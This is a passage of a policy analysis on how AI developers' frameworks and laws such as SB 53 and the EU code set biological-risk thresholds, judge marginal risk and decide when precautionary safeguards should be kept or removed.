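In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes filters on a narrow class of dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Ho and Berg quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional.

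The evidence at the time would probably not have met a demand for proof. In Anthropic's planning trial, novices with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, but the company had set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times. Ho and Berg found this threshold puzzling because the control group's reference score was 25%. If the scale stops at 100%, no group could score more than four times as high, so the threshold could not be reached. Anthropic did not publish the scale's range.

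In a small 2024 laboratory pilot, eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had thought. Someone who wanted proof of added risk before supporting safeguards could cite the pilot against them, but it didn't help a company trying to rule the risk out.

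OpenAI has similarly treated its models as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It adds that some tests can rule out dangerous ability but cannot establish it, because a model that fails is below the threshold but one that passes could be on either side.

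The cautious rule gets harder to satisfy as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like. The same could happen in biology. Once models answer nearly every question on the easy tests correctly, those tests no longer provide reassurance, and only slow, expensive trials are left.

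### Thresholds and rival models in the companies' frameworks

The main developers define their biological thresholds in terms of help to people with limited skill or resources, but they choose different baselines.

| Developer and date of wording | What the model would have to provide | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | None stated |
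| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company repeated it in May 2026. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more training than many participants in novice trials had. Anthropic has a second threshold for new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The suggested baseline for this threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

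The stated baselines are all fixed, but all three companies also let other developers' models affect what happens next.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it turned that standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, reasoning that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic may now argue that its own models add relatively little risk "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on this argument while risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the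 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve.

These rules leave the existing biological safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts those safeguards among the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do. The marginal-risk argument could matter more for a future model that remained dangerous with those safeguards in place.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it could still weaken them a great deal if the other company's were very weak. The condition about overall risk is also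 vulnerable to baseline drift.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats comparison with other public models as an ordinary part of judging the risk that remains after safeguards. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low. It may also consider how often people have tried to misuse those models. Google DeepMind does not place the special conditions on this comparison that Anthropic and OpenAI do. Reflection went further with Beam and made comparison with other open models part of the risk rating itself.

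Meta has changed both its risk threshold and what it promises to do when a model crosses it. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, a model reached the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce the risk. That wording set a demanding test of marginal risk, because a model can hardly be a unique source of help if a rival's model offers the same. Under the 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model only has to "substantially contribute", which is an easier threshold to meet. But in the sentence where Meta had promised to stop development, it now promises only to apply a list of measures.

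### What the law asks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The threshold for deaths is far below those used in most biological risk estimates. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would exceed it by a factor of 2,000. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the company now works with two definitions.

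The size of the harm affects which evidence is relevant. A toxin that does not spread could kill more than 50 people, and making it may require different skills from making a virus that starts an epidemic. A trial that found no uplift for the virus would therefore not rule out catastrophic risk from the model under the Californian definition.

SB 53 also contains a version of the principle of substitution. It excludes risk from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot, so the baseline is fixed and excludes language models. The exclusion covers only information, and it is less clear how it would apply to a model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a user's description using only facts found in textbooks.

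In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they model and estimate severe risks and decide whether these are acceptable, which puts more of the burden of proof on them. To meet that burden, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

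The code also allows a limited comparison with other models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". The comparison lets a developer do less work on a model that resembles one already accepted as safe. Unlike the usual argument about marginal risk, it requires the existing model to be safe itself, so a company could not use it to justify a dangerous model by pointing to another dangerous model.

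Neither set of rules specifies how much uplift is too much or how a developer should measure it. Jackson and colleagues note that the European code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists disagree about what those methods are. Two companies could therefore run the same trial, get the same interval of 0.7 to 2.6, and defend opposite decisions about releasing the model.

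### Whether the companies' tests measure the risk

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological tests and concluded that the tests covered only part of what an attacker would need to do. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The tests hardly covered access to a laboratory, and the written trials could not measure manual skill.

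Much of the rest was too opaque to judge. Companies have good reason to keep dangerous details private, but Ho and Berg point out that the companies also left out harmless ones, such as the range of a score. The amount of testing also varied widely. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

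A rule that requires proof of added risk has a serious problem, because it would reward companies that run no tests and so produce no such proof. A cautious rule would instead require safeguards for untested models by default. This approach fits Ho and Berg's view that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified despite the weak evidence of danger.

### Companies as their own judges

The cautious rule still leaves the company to decide whether it has ruled out the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision in ordinary cases. Outside experts must review a risk report only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. A separate, roughly annual outside review checks whether the company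 followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Similar complaints come up about other developers. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that the company released a new model in July 2026 on the basis of its own teams' judgement that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

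Companies also write the standards they apply. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3, Anthropic changed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that many users sharing a way past the filters was more likely than theft by a few employees. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, a month before judging that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the new threshold. Both revisions may have been improvements, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a standard because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient.

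Ho and Berg observe that developers have an incentive to test too little or play down their findings, because safeguards cause friction. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and on OpenAI's models went against that incentive, which is some evidence that companies will act on weak warnings when the burden is bearable. However, filtering a narrow set of questions is a much smaller burden than cancelling a release. Tests by outside organisations would be more convincing, particularly if they set the pass mark before seeing the results.

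### When precaution should end

Another objection is that "we cannot rule it out" is nearly impossible to refute. A trial that finds no uplift may have been too small or used the wrong task, and there is always a more skilled user to worry about. The standard for safeguards is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds the planned protections against misuse reasonable but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

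The objection is right about the wording, but a precaution does not need to be a proven claim about the world to be worth taking. It has to be worth its cost. Safeguards pay for themselves if

p × H × e > C,

where p is the probability that the model adds a material risk, H is the yearly harm if it does, e is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and C is their yearly cost, including the legitimate research they obstruct.

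Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model adds 500 expected deaths a year, and safeguards would prevent half of them. The safeguards would then prevent 25 expected deaths a year. Righetti's calculation valued each life at a little over $8 million, so they would be worth up to about $210 million a year. If better evidence reduced the probability to 1%, they would be worth up to about $21 million, and a developer whose filters cost $50 million a year should then remove them. The inputs are guesses, but stating them makes it clear what evidence would change the decision.

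A developer could make the same commitment in terms of a trial. Before the trial starts, the company would name the largest uplift it would accept, either as a ratio or as a gain in percentage points, like the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. It would remove the safeguards if the whole interval estimated for the uplift fell below that limit. If the limit were a doubling and 6.6% of the control group succeeded, as in Active Site's 2025 trial, a harmless model would have an 80% chance of passing with about 460 people per group, six times as many as in that trial. The company would probably have released a stronger model before the results arrived, but it could still remove the filters from the tested model and weaker ones.
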